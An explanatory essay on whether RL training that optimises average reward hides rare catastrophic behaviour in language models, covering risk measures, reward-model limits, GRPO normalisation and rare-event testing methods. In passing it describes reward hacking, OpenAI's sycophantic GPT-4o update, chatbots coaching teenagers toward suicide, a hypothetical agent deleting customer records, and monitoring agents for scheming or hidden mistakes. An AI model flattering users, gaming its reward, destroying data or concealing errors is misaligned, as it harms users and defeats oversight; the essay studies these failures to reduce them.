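# Do training objectives based on averages hide rare catastrophes in AI systems?

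## Returns, averages and tails: the background

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a rule turns the result into a number, and training adjusts the system so that the number rises on average. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and the method is now a standard stage in making the large language models behind chatbots. Its reliance on an average worries some researchers, because a system can have an excellent average and still do something terrible once in a thousand tries, or once in a million. One line of research, which borrows much of its mathematics from finance, proposes training on the bad outcomes specifically or putting a limit on them. Whether that would work depends on how information about the bad outcomes is lost during training, and explaining that requires a few terms.

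### Policies, episodes and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step its battery is either high or low, and the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. A *policy* sets the probability that the robot takes each action in each situation. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. If we treat one afternoon's work as an *episode*, its *return*, R, is the total reward for that afternoon. An afternoon with nine cans and one rescue has a return of 6.

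The next afternoon may go differently under the same policy, since searching on a low battery is a gamble. So a policy has a whole distribution of returns, and a training procedure that has to rank policies needs to boil each distribution down to one number. The usual choice is the *expected return*:

J(π) = E[R]

Here π is the policy and E is the average over all the randomness in the episode's starting situation, the environment's behaviour and the policy's own choices. Sutton and Barto make the strong claim, which they call the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. For the robot, this implies that a rescue is exactly as bad as three cans are good, so a change of policy that brings in four more cans for every extra rescue is an improvement. A designer who thinks rescues are worse than that can replace the −3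 with −300, and each rescue will then count as the full −300 in the average.

A language model fits the same scheme. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025), the state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or a piece of one), the episode ends when the response does, and the response as a whole receives one reward. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that work on language models usually leaves it out, so the return of a response is its score. The average is then taken over prompts and over the many responses the model might give to each.

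### How training raises the average

The common way to raise J(π) is a *policy gradient*. Developers sample responses from the model, score each one, and then change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the company's procedure in nearly these words.

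A piece of calculus makes this more than a rule of thumb. The expected return is a sum over every possible episode τ of its probability times its return, Σ p(τ)R(τ), and nobody can add up every possible response to every prompt. But the slope of that sum, as the parameters change, equals an average over the model's own episodes:

∇J = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the episode more likely, and the first is the weight given to that direction. A batch of samples is therefore enough to estimate which direction raises the average return. The environment's probabilities don't depend on the parameters, so they drop out of the slope and the trainers don't need to know them. Trainers usually also subtract a *baseline* from the return, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, so that a response counts as good only if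 it beats the baseline. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace policy-gradient algorithms for language models from REINFORCE (1992) through PPO (2017) to GRPO (2024) and find that they all have the same objective. The algorithms differ in how they use samples and assign the reward. The survey leaves out some popular methods, including direct preference optimisation, which fits a model directly to data about which responses people prefer, but Lambert describes that method as a shorter route to the same optimisation problem.

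### Training from human feedback

The rules of chess determine the score, but no such rule exists for scoring a helpful answer to a worried person's question, so developers learn how to score answers from people. The method that Lambert treats as standard comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model and has three steps. Leading models now go through many more rounds, but the parts are still recognisable.

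The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that can only continue text and train it to imitate good answers, about 10,000 in the early recipe, until it responds to questions as an assistant would.

In the second step people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a separate network, the *reward model*, to their choices. It gives every response a score r. The usual formula ties scores to choices through the difference between them:

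P(a person prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Under this formula, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response with a 2-point lead is preferred about 88 per cent of the time. A 10-point lead already predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored response more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so comparisons alone can hardly teach a reward model that a rare, disastrous response belongs a thousand points below another. They can show that the response is worse, but when the gap is that large, they mostly can't show how much worse.

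The third step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward and a brake on how far the model may move. The brake is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref a frozen reference model, normally the one from the first step. For a single response the charge is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one. If training makes a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the charge is about 2.3β. The penalty bites hardest when the new model often produces text that the reference model would almost never have written, which is also where the reward model is least likely to have seen anything similar. Lambert reports that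 many developers switch the penalty off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

The penalty is also an average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the score, which makes the objective the expected value of a single quantity again.

### The score and what people want

Training uses a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, which is what the designers want but may be unable to write down. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

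Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define the distinction exactly in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the values to the owner are 1 and 2. They call a proxy *hackable* when the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such pair exists among the robot's fixed cleaning plans. This is possible only because the set of policies is limited. They prove that once every randomised policy is allowed, every proxy is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that the standard is strict, since a single misranked pair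 makes a proxy hackable, whether or not training would ever reach that pair.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as what occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the starting policy. Under either definition, the problem in practice is proxy exploitation, where the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same or falls.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said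 before launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good.

### Two policies with the same average

We can leave aside the trouble with proxies by assuming that the score is exactly right. Policy A always returns 10, while Policy B returns 11 with probability 0.999 and −989 with probability 0.001.

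J(A) = 10

J(B) = 0.999 × 11 + 0.001 × (−989) = 10.989 − 0.989 = 10

If the objective is expected return alone, A and B rank equally. The disaster lowers B's average by one point, which B's higher return in ordinary episodes exactly offsets. If the disaster were slightly worse, at −1,089, A's average would be higher by 0.1. With the original disaster, raising B's ordinary return from 11 to 11.01 would put B ahead.

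The same tie appears in training. Suppose a model follows B with probability p and A otherwise. Its expected return is 10 for every p, so the average gradient is zero. Measured against a baseline of 10, each ordinary episode of B scores +1 and gives B a small push up, while a disaster scores −999 and gives B a large push down. The 999 small pushes and one large push expected in a thousand episodes of B cancel, but only if the disaster appears in the sample.

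Policy A's returns appear on a chart as a single spike at 10. Policy B's appear as a spike of almost the same height at 11 and another, one-thousandth as tall, at −989. The difference is easy to miss because the spikes at 10 and 11 nearly merge on an axis long enough to include −989. The worst few per cent of a distribution of returns are its *lower tail*, and the best few per cent are its *upper tail*. A's return is 10 in both tails, while B's upper tail contains only 11s and its lower tail includes the −989. Chaudhary et al. and Liu et al. both object to averages because very good responses can offset very bad ones.

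A *risk measure* is a rule that turns a whole distribution of returns into one number. The mean is the simplest, and two alternatives recur in this literature. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return below which the worst fraction α of outcomes falls. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return within that worst fraction. So CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. A smaller α is more cautious, and α = 1 gives the plain mean. *Return Capping* (2025), a paper on training with CVaR, defines α this way.

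Papers about costs reverse the convention. High costs are bad, so the harmful tail is the upper one, and the level is usually the share of outcomes that the measure leaves out. *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) gives 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 as typical levels, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) specifies a level "close to 1". A level of 0.95 on costs corresponds to α = 0.05 on returns, with the sign flipped. Applying 0.95 to returns without converting it would average the worst 95 per cent of episodes, which is nearly the mean. Chaudhary and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, with costs above a quantile in the introduction and returns below one in the definitions.

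Neither definition of reward hacking would catch a switch from A to B, because both compare expected returns and the true expected return is the same for each policy. Using a proxy reward can make the problem worse. If a reward model mistook the disaster for an ordinary success and scored it 11, B would average 11 and rank above A. B's scores would also have no bad tail, so no risk measure applied to them could detect the disaster. With the correct score, the −989 appears in B's distribution of returns and is included in its average, but that average is still 10, the same as A's, so the average alone can't distinguish the two policies.

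## What it means for an average to hide a catastrophe

The average included a score for Policy B's disaster. Averages can hide disasters in other ways too, and people who complain about averages often don't distinguish between them. For example, an AI agent that writes software for a company and occasionally deletes the customer records could still have a good average score, for any of three reasons.

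One is *averaging*, as with Policy B. The deletions happen during training and the agent loses many points for each one, but it finishes every other job slightly faster because it skips the backups. The small gains add up to as much as the loss.

An average can also hide a catastrophe through *sampling*. The agent would lose just as many points for deleting records, but it deletes them only when the disk is full, and no disk fills up in the training environment.

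The last is *specification*. The agent deletes records during training but is not penalized, because the score depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests. The program passes, so the episode counts as a success.

Anyone with complete training logs could tell these cases apart. Averaging leaves episodes with terrible scores in the logs, sampling leaves no bad episodes, and specification leaves bad episodes with good scores. The remedy depends on the case, because a method that gives extra weight to low scores can't work without them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses the sampling problem by generating low-scoring responses more often than the model would on its own.

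Published complaints about averages don't always separate averaging from other causes of failure. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) says that expected return may hide severe losses in a small fraction of episodes, which is a claim about averaging. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes the same claim about training on expected win rates, and supports it with real cases of chatbots that coached teenagers towards suicide and of adults with no history of mental illness who fell into delusions that lasted for weeks. These cases are poor evidence that averaging was the cause. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user may have earned high scores for agreeing, as OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update suggests, which would be a specification failure. Training may also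 have included nothing like a conversation that goes on for three weeks.

### The averaging argument and the reply to it

Taken alone, the averaging argument has four premises:

1. Every policy produces a distribution of returns.
2. Expected return depends on that distribution only through its mean, so two policies with the same mean tie.
3. Some policies that tie differ greatly in how often they end in disaster, as A and B do.
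4. A sensible designer would prefer A to B.

It follows that expected return leaves out something a sensible designer cares about. The first three premises are arithmetic. The problem is holding the fourth while also insisting that −989 is the right score for the disaster.

The reply comes from expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Two axioms require that the person can compare any two gambles and never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The *continuity* axiom implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. The *independence* axiom says that if the person prefers one gamble to another, they still do when both are mixed, in the same proportion,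 with a third.

The theorem also gives a way to find the numbers. Keep 10 for what Policy A delivers and 11 for an ordinary success of Policy B, and ask the designer what chance q of disaster would make B exactly as attractive as A. The disaster's score x then has to satisfy

(1 − q) × 11 + q × x = 10, so x = 11 − 1/q

The disaster score x is −989 for a designer who would tolerate one disaster in a thousand, and −999,989 for one who would tolerate only one in a million. A designer who prefers A to B, with its one disaster in a thousand, must therefore score a disaster below −989, and any such score makes B's average lower than A's. At −990, for example, B's average is 10.989 − 0.990 = 9.999, while A's is 10.

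On this view, A and B tied only because of the number chosen for the example. If −989 accurately measures how bad the disaster is, the designer has no reason to prefer A, because the score already accounts for that badness. A designer who still prefers A has made the score too mild and should correct it.

This strong reply also explains why risk aversion doesn't by itself refute averaging. Someone who turns down a fair bet on their house is maximising average utility, because losing the house would lower their utility more than winning a second one would raise it. Critics of averages often have in mind an average of money, clicks or test scores, but the quantity to maximise in expected utility theory has always been average utility.

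### Three objections

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that became a well-known problem for the independence axiom. In the usual version, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many of the same people take the chance of five million. No assignment of utilities allows both choices, because the first implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) exceeds 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and the second implies the reverse.

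A designer of AI systems might well have preferences of this kind. Removing a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster may seem worth a great deal. But if the same disaster already has a 50 per cent chance of happening for unrelated reasons, cutting the total from 50.05 to 50 per cent may seem hardly worth the trouble. The independence axiom of expected utility theory rules out this combination of preferences. Some defenders of the theory call such preferences mistakes. Others redescribe the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a certain million counts as worse than just getting nothing.

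The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality*, from 2013, that these preferences can be perfectly rational. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With r(p) = p the result is the ordinary mean. With r(p) = p², which is more cautious, Policy B is worth

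−989 + 0.999² × 1,000 = 9.001

and Policy A is still worth 10. So a designer can agree that −989 is exactly how bad the disaster is and prefer A all the same. The extra caution belongs to the designer's attitude to the gamble as a whole, and no rescoring of single outcomes captures it in every choice. Critics point to the price: someone who reasons this way will sometimes refuse free information, or make a plan and then decline to carry it out. Philosophers haven't settled whether that price is too high, and a case for risk measures can rest on Buchak's view without much embarrassment.

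The remaining objection is that an average over many gamblers can hide the ruin of a typical one. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argued that economists confuse this average with what happens to one gambler over time. His example is a coin toss that raises your wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a toss, so if a crowd of players start with $100 each, their average after a hundred tosses is about $13,000. But a head and a tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who tosses fifty heads and fifty tails ends up with 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for nearly all of the crowd's average.

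Economists were unimpressed, and Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang defended expected utility theory in the same journal the following year. The standard answer is that the theory averages utility, and a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses Peters's bet because it lowers that logarithm on average. Peters's growth-rate criterion and logarithmic utility therefore give the same advice about this bet. The dispute is over whether the advice comes from the dynamics of wealth or from the gambler's tastes.

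I think the useful question in this dispute for AI training is where an episode ends, that is, what the designer adds up.

Suppose a company plans to run its system for 10,000 episodes and the disaster would end the project. Policy A earns 100,000 in total. Policy B lasts about 1,000 episodes on average before its disaster, so its expected total is about 10,000. The two policies have the same average score over one episode, but a plain average over the whole project shows the tenfold difference. The designer could also get the right ranking by including the value of the lost episodes in the disaster's penalty.

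### Rewards that stop at a limit

The expected utility defence holds only if the training update reflects how bad a disaster is in full. Several common techniques prevent this, even when the designers know how bad the disaster is.

The oldest example is reward clipping. In 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single learning method on seven Atari games whose scores had very different scales. They turned every positive reward into +1 and every negative reward into −1 so that they could use the same settings for all the games. They acknowledged that this removed the difference between large and small rewards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but a clipped agent gets no extra reward for eating a ghost instead of a pellet. In 2016 Hado van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method that rescales the learning targets during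 training. Their agent did much better in some games and worse in others.

The designer of the can-collecting robot raised the penalty for a rescue from −3 to −300, but clipping would turn both penalties into −1, which only cancels the reward for one can. Clipping can also make an agent prefer the worse of two policies. If ordinary episodes earn +1, an agent trained on clipped rewards prefers a policy that loses a million points once per thousand episodes to one that loses a single point twice per thousand, because each loss counts as −1.

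Many rewards for language models have a built-in limit, so they don't need clipping. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, science and code. In the games that Horwitz and colleagues study, the payoff is the probability that a person prefers one response to another, which can't fall below 0. If a response appears once in a thousand times and loses every comparison, it therefore lowers the average win rate by at most 0.001, whether it is clumsy or lethal. The study's risk measures can give lost comparisons more weight, but the payoffs don't show how much worse a lethal response is than a clumsy one.

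### What comparisons leave out

Reward models are usually fitted to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 10 points means that only about one vote in 22,000 goes against the higher-scoring option. To distinguish that gap from one of 1,000 points, developers would have to detect that rare contrary vote. Labellers make mistakes far more often than that. If they click the wrong button once in a hundred times, agreement stops at 99 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of only 4.6 points.

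Comparisons with intermediate responses can extend the scale, because the gaps between successive responses add up. But at 4.6 points per step, a drop of 1,000 points would take more than two hundred steps, each to a response clearly worse than the last.

Ni and Lai quantify this difficulty by proving a bound on how far a learner's choices fall short of the best policy. The bound grows in proportion to 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the comparison curve over the gaps that can occur. For the usual curve, the slope is 1/4 at a gap of zero and about 1/22,000 at a gap of 10, so allowing gaps that large makes this part of the guarantee about 5,500 times weaker. The learner may still do better than the bound guarantees.

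Cleaner labels wouldn't solve the problem, because agreement that one answer is worse doesn't show how much worse it is. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a typing error to the same answer with one, so a typing error can produce as wide a gap in scores as a fatal dose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures severity by asking people what risks they would accept, whereas labellers only choose between two finished responses.

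### How GRPO cancels the size of a failure

Even when a response is scored perfectly, the next stage of training can discard the size of the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which trainers sample a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that work, and score each one. They then subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. The result, called the response's *advantage*, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

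Suppose that G − 1 responses score r and one failure scores r − L, where L is the size of the loss. Then:

mean = r − L/G

failure − mean = −L(G − 1)/G

Each of the other responses is L/G above the mean. Averaging the squared distances gives a variance of L²(G − 1)/G², so

standard deviation = L√(G − 1)/G

advantage of the failure = −√(G − 1)

L cancels out, so in a group of 8 the failure gets −2.65 and each of the other responses gets +0.38, whether the failure was a punctuation error or caused many deaths. Some implementations divide by G − 1 when they compute the variance, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in a similar derivation, which changes the failure's score to −2.47. With two responses, only the sign of the difference between their rewards matters, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

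The other responses needn't have equal scores. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that no advantage in a group can exceed √(G − 1) in size, and that as one score becomes more extreme, the differences between the other responses' advantages shrink towards zero. They regard the extreme score as contamination and design a method to limit its influence, whereas a safety researcher would want to preserve that influence. A method that uses only the scores can't distinguish a corrupted score from an accurate report of a catastrophe, so protecting against corrupted scores also weakens the signal from real catastrophes.

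The division can even make training favour B over A when the two are tied. Suppose a model chooses between the two policies, B ends in disaster at random, and each group contains four responses from each policy. About four groups in a thousand will include a disaster. The table shows the sum of the advantages of B's four responses, which determines whether training moves the model towards B.

| Group | Groups per thousand | B's total, mean subtracted | B's total, also divided by standard deviation |
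|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 996 | +2 | +4 |
| One disaster | 4 | −498 | −1.5 |
| Sum over a thousand groups | 1,000 | 0 | about +3,980 |

Subtracting the mean preserves the tie, but with the division, training pushes the model steadily towards B. It would push almost as strongly if the disaster scored minus a billion. The expected utility defence doesn't cover this case, because the procedure no longer maximises the average of the score the designer wrote.

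Rare failures don't always get too little weight, however. Some training methods take each reward's difference from the group average and divide it by the group's standard deviation. When half the responses in a group fail, each failure gets a weight of −1, while a lone failure in a group of 8 gets more than twice that. If the failure is a recognisable kind of response, training can directly make it less likely. But the division also removes differences in severity, so a rare catastrophe gets the same weight as an equally rare trivial failure.

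### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The change was meant to correct a different distortion, in which questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong receive too much weight. But it also makes the update depend on L again.

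Others have found practical reasons to drop the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 can receive much the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and reports faster improvement without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it gives better and more varied responses when the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry-style model. *AlphaBet* (2026) perhaps gives the clearest evidence that the division changes the goal. Its models were trained to forecast events under scoring rules in which honest probabilities earn the best average score. With the division, the models picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before, but their probabilities became too extreme.

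The division is sometimes useful. In *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to call software tools produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time under ordinary GRPO and 0 per cent of the time when the division was removed. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports that the division improved a driving system because the same loss of scale, which the engineers wanted here, let small corrections to the planned path count alongside large errors.

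Current practice differs on whether to divide by the standard deviation. DeepSeek did so in 2024, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) only subtracts the mean. *GLM-5* keeps the division for reasoning problems and drops it for agents that carry out long tasks. *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (November 2026) still divides, with groups of eight. *Magistral* (2025) and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) use a standard deviation from a whole batch or part of one, after finding little difference in performance between the options. The test in *The Art of Scaling* used mathematics problems with checkable answers, where one wrong answer is as bad as another, so it couldn't have revealed a loss of information about severity.

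Normalising over a batch raises the limit on an advantage's size but doesn't remove it. In a batch of 48 prompts with 16 responses each, if one failure is the only response scored differently, its advantage is −26.8 for any L. Leaving out the division removes the limit, but trainers commonly cap the size of each update, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales updates according to the size of recent ones. Both can shrink the effect of one very large penalty.

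An average can reflect how severe a failure is only if the individual scores do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with a language model that grades responses against written rubrics. This avoids some of the limits of comparison data, but on a rubric scored from 0 to 10, a fatal answer gets the same 0 as a useless one.

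## Disasters that training never samples

However large the penalty for a disaster, it can't affect training if the disaster never happens there. The version of Policy B whose disaster scores −999,989 and happens once in a million episodes has an expected return of 10, but trainers see only the average over the episodes they sample. A training run with 100,000 episodes of B has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no disaster, in which case the average return is 11. Making the penalty a thousand times larger wouldn't change any update in that run.

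### Rare failures and clean tests

If each of N independent samples has probability p of ending in disaster, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. A million samples therefore have a 37 per cent chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. After release, a billion uses of the same system would produce about a thousand such failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that a behaviour this rare could occur thousands of times a day in widely used language models.

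Testers can use the same formula to set an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that gets through n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were above about 3/n, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. Statisticians therefore put the rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, and call this the *rule of three*. A limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A limit of one in a million takes about three million, and would still allow a thousand disasters in a billion uses.

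Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, ran into this problem with agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than were used in training, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall. When the researchers used random testing to compare 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them.

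The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that somebody would notice a failure. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. No real conversation set off the highest-level alert, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the total was 30 million, the rule would put the rate of top-level alerts below one in ten million. But that limit applies only to alerts from one monitor inside one company, and it would be the same if the monitor had missed an agent's scheming.

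### Why training stalls

A policy gradient directly suppresses a bad response only when the model produces it during training. As bad responses become rarer, training has fewer chances to suppress them further. Other samples help indirectly. Raising the probability of good responses leaves less for bad ones, and suppressing one bad response, such as an insult, may also make similar ones less likely.

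A model with only two possible responses shows how severe the slowdown is. Let the bad response have probability p and score L points less than the good one, and let training adjust a single parameter, the logarithm of the odds of the bad response. The slope of the expected return is −Lp(1 − p), and each small change in the parameter changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. For small p, following the gradient therefore reduces p at a rate proportional to

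L × p²

which means that 1/p grows by about the same amount at every step. Getting p from 1/100 to 1/1,000 adds 900 to 1/p, and getting it from there to 1/10,000 adds another 9,000. Each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. A larger L speeds this up in proportion, but the calculation assumes that the trainers know the exact gradient. In practice they estimate it from samples, and once p is far below one over the number of samples, they will probably never draw the bad response at all.

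### Producing bad responses on purpose

Stephen Zhao and colleagues set out to keep the supply of bad responses going in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, the *proposal*, alongside the main one. The proposal learns to generate responses y to a prompt x roughly in proportion to

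π(y | x) × e^(−λr(x, y))

where π is the main model's probability, r is the reward and λ sets how strongly the formula favours low rewards. A response gets a high value if it scores badly and the main model is still fairly likely to give it. Because the proposal matches this target only approximately, the trainers give each of its responses an *importance weight*, the target's value divided by the proposal's own probability. The main model then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on its own responses, together with a step that lowers the probability of the weighted bad ones.

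In the two-response example, the second kind of step pushes against the bad response with about the same force as p falls, as long as that response makes up nearly all of the weighted sample. Each tenfold reduction in p then takes about as many steps as the last.

The researchers first applied the usual policy gradient, with its baseline, to the low-scoring responses. This worked badly because the baseline was the average of a bad batch, so training made the least bad responses more likely. The model learned to give poor answers that were not quite the poorest. The final version lowers the probability of every response in the weighted sample.

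In their first experiment, they trained DistilGPT2, a small model from before the chatbot era, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any word from a hand-made list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Standard methods cut that probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it and finished much lower. The average rewards were nearly identical throughout, so they would not have revealed this difference.

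The larger experiments used a model with 135 million parameters, which wrote up to 20 tokens, and one with a billion, which wrote up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. RePULSe needs samples from two models, so when the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples, it made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of bad outputs, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already fairly rare. Models trained with RePULSe also seemed harder to break with an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt, but that test used only ten prompts.

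These larger tests provide little evidence about one-in-a-million failures. Each trained copy of the smaller model answered 10,000 new prompts five times, so even 50,000 clean answers would bound its failure rate at only about one in 17,000. Each copy of the billion-parameter model gave 10,000 answers. The larger tests also defined "bad" as a reward-model score below −5 or −7, whereas the toy test used a word list that was separate from the reward. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, the proposal isn't steered toward that answer and the evaluation doesn't count it.

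Zhao and colleagues could halve the updates partly because they used strong KL penalties, which brought training close to its end point. With weaker penalties, RePULSe after two passes through the prompts did far worse than standard methods after four, though it could still beat them when both had two. The researchers also expect the proposal to have more trouble learning when the starting model is already well behaved, because there are fewer bad responses to learn from. That would be a problem for a method aimed at rare failures, and nobody yet knows how much it matters for the largest models.

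### Making rare situations common

Sometimes the rare event is a situation, such as the full disk that led the coding agent to delete customer records. If engineers can simulate the situation, they can make it happen as often as they like, then weight the results to correct for the extra frequency. This correction, called *importance sampling*, uses the same kind of weights as RePULSe.

Suppose one job in a million encounters a full disk, and the engineers simulate a full disk in half of their test jobs. Each full-disk job then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, and each ordinary job gets a weight of almost 2. If the agent deletes records in 100 of 1,000 test jobs, all with full disks, the estimated rate in real use is 100 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in five million. Ordinary testing would need millions of jobs to find one case.

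Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built this correction into a learning algorithm that also adjusts how often it simulates the rare event. They tested it on a plan for a telecommunications network connecting ten North American cities with the fewest possible links, so any broken link cut off part of the network and led to large penalties. Each link failed about once in four years, but the algorithm ended up simulating a failure of each link about every 54 days. Its estimate of the plan's value converged much faster than that of a standard method using the natural failure rate.

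Their approach needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and the engineers must know the true rate. The event must also be independent of what the agent does, as a gust of wind or a broken cable is. A full disk may meet this condition, but a decision to deceive a user does not. Someone must also have thought of an event, even one as ordinary as a full disk, for the simulator to include it.

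Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) used the idea to train policies, rather than to evaluate a fixed plan as in the network experiment. Their method learns which conditions to simulate, then weights the results so that the gradient estimates stay correct on average for the real environment. It did much better than existing policy gradient methods on several tasks with significant rare events.

### Searching for the failures

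Uesato and colleagues found a fall by the humanoid agent in a median of 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 110,000. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen often during training, so the researchers trained a network on those records to predict the chance of a fall from the body's starting position. They then generated many starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. In a driving simulator, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as this approach to find crashes.

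A search like this finds failures but doesn't by itself give their rate, because the tester has chosen hard cases. The researchers could also recover the rate by using importance weights. They needed 15,000 episodes, instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true fall rate 95 per cent of the time.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That's reasonable for falling over, but it would be much less reasonable for a failure that requires skill, such as hiding a mistake from a reviewer, which an early version of an agent may be unable to do. The experiments also showed that rechecking old failures can miss others. One humanoid agent didn't fall when restarted from any of the positions that had caused a fall in training, but it still fell from other positions.

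### Estimating the chance of an output nobody has seen

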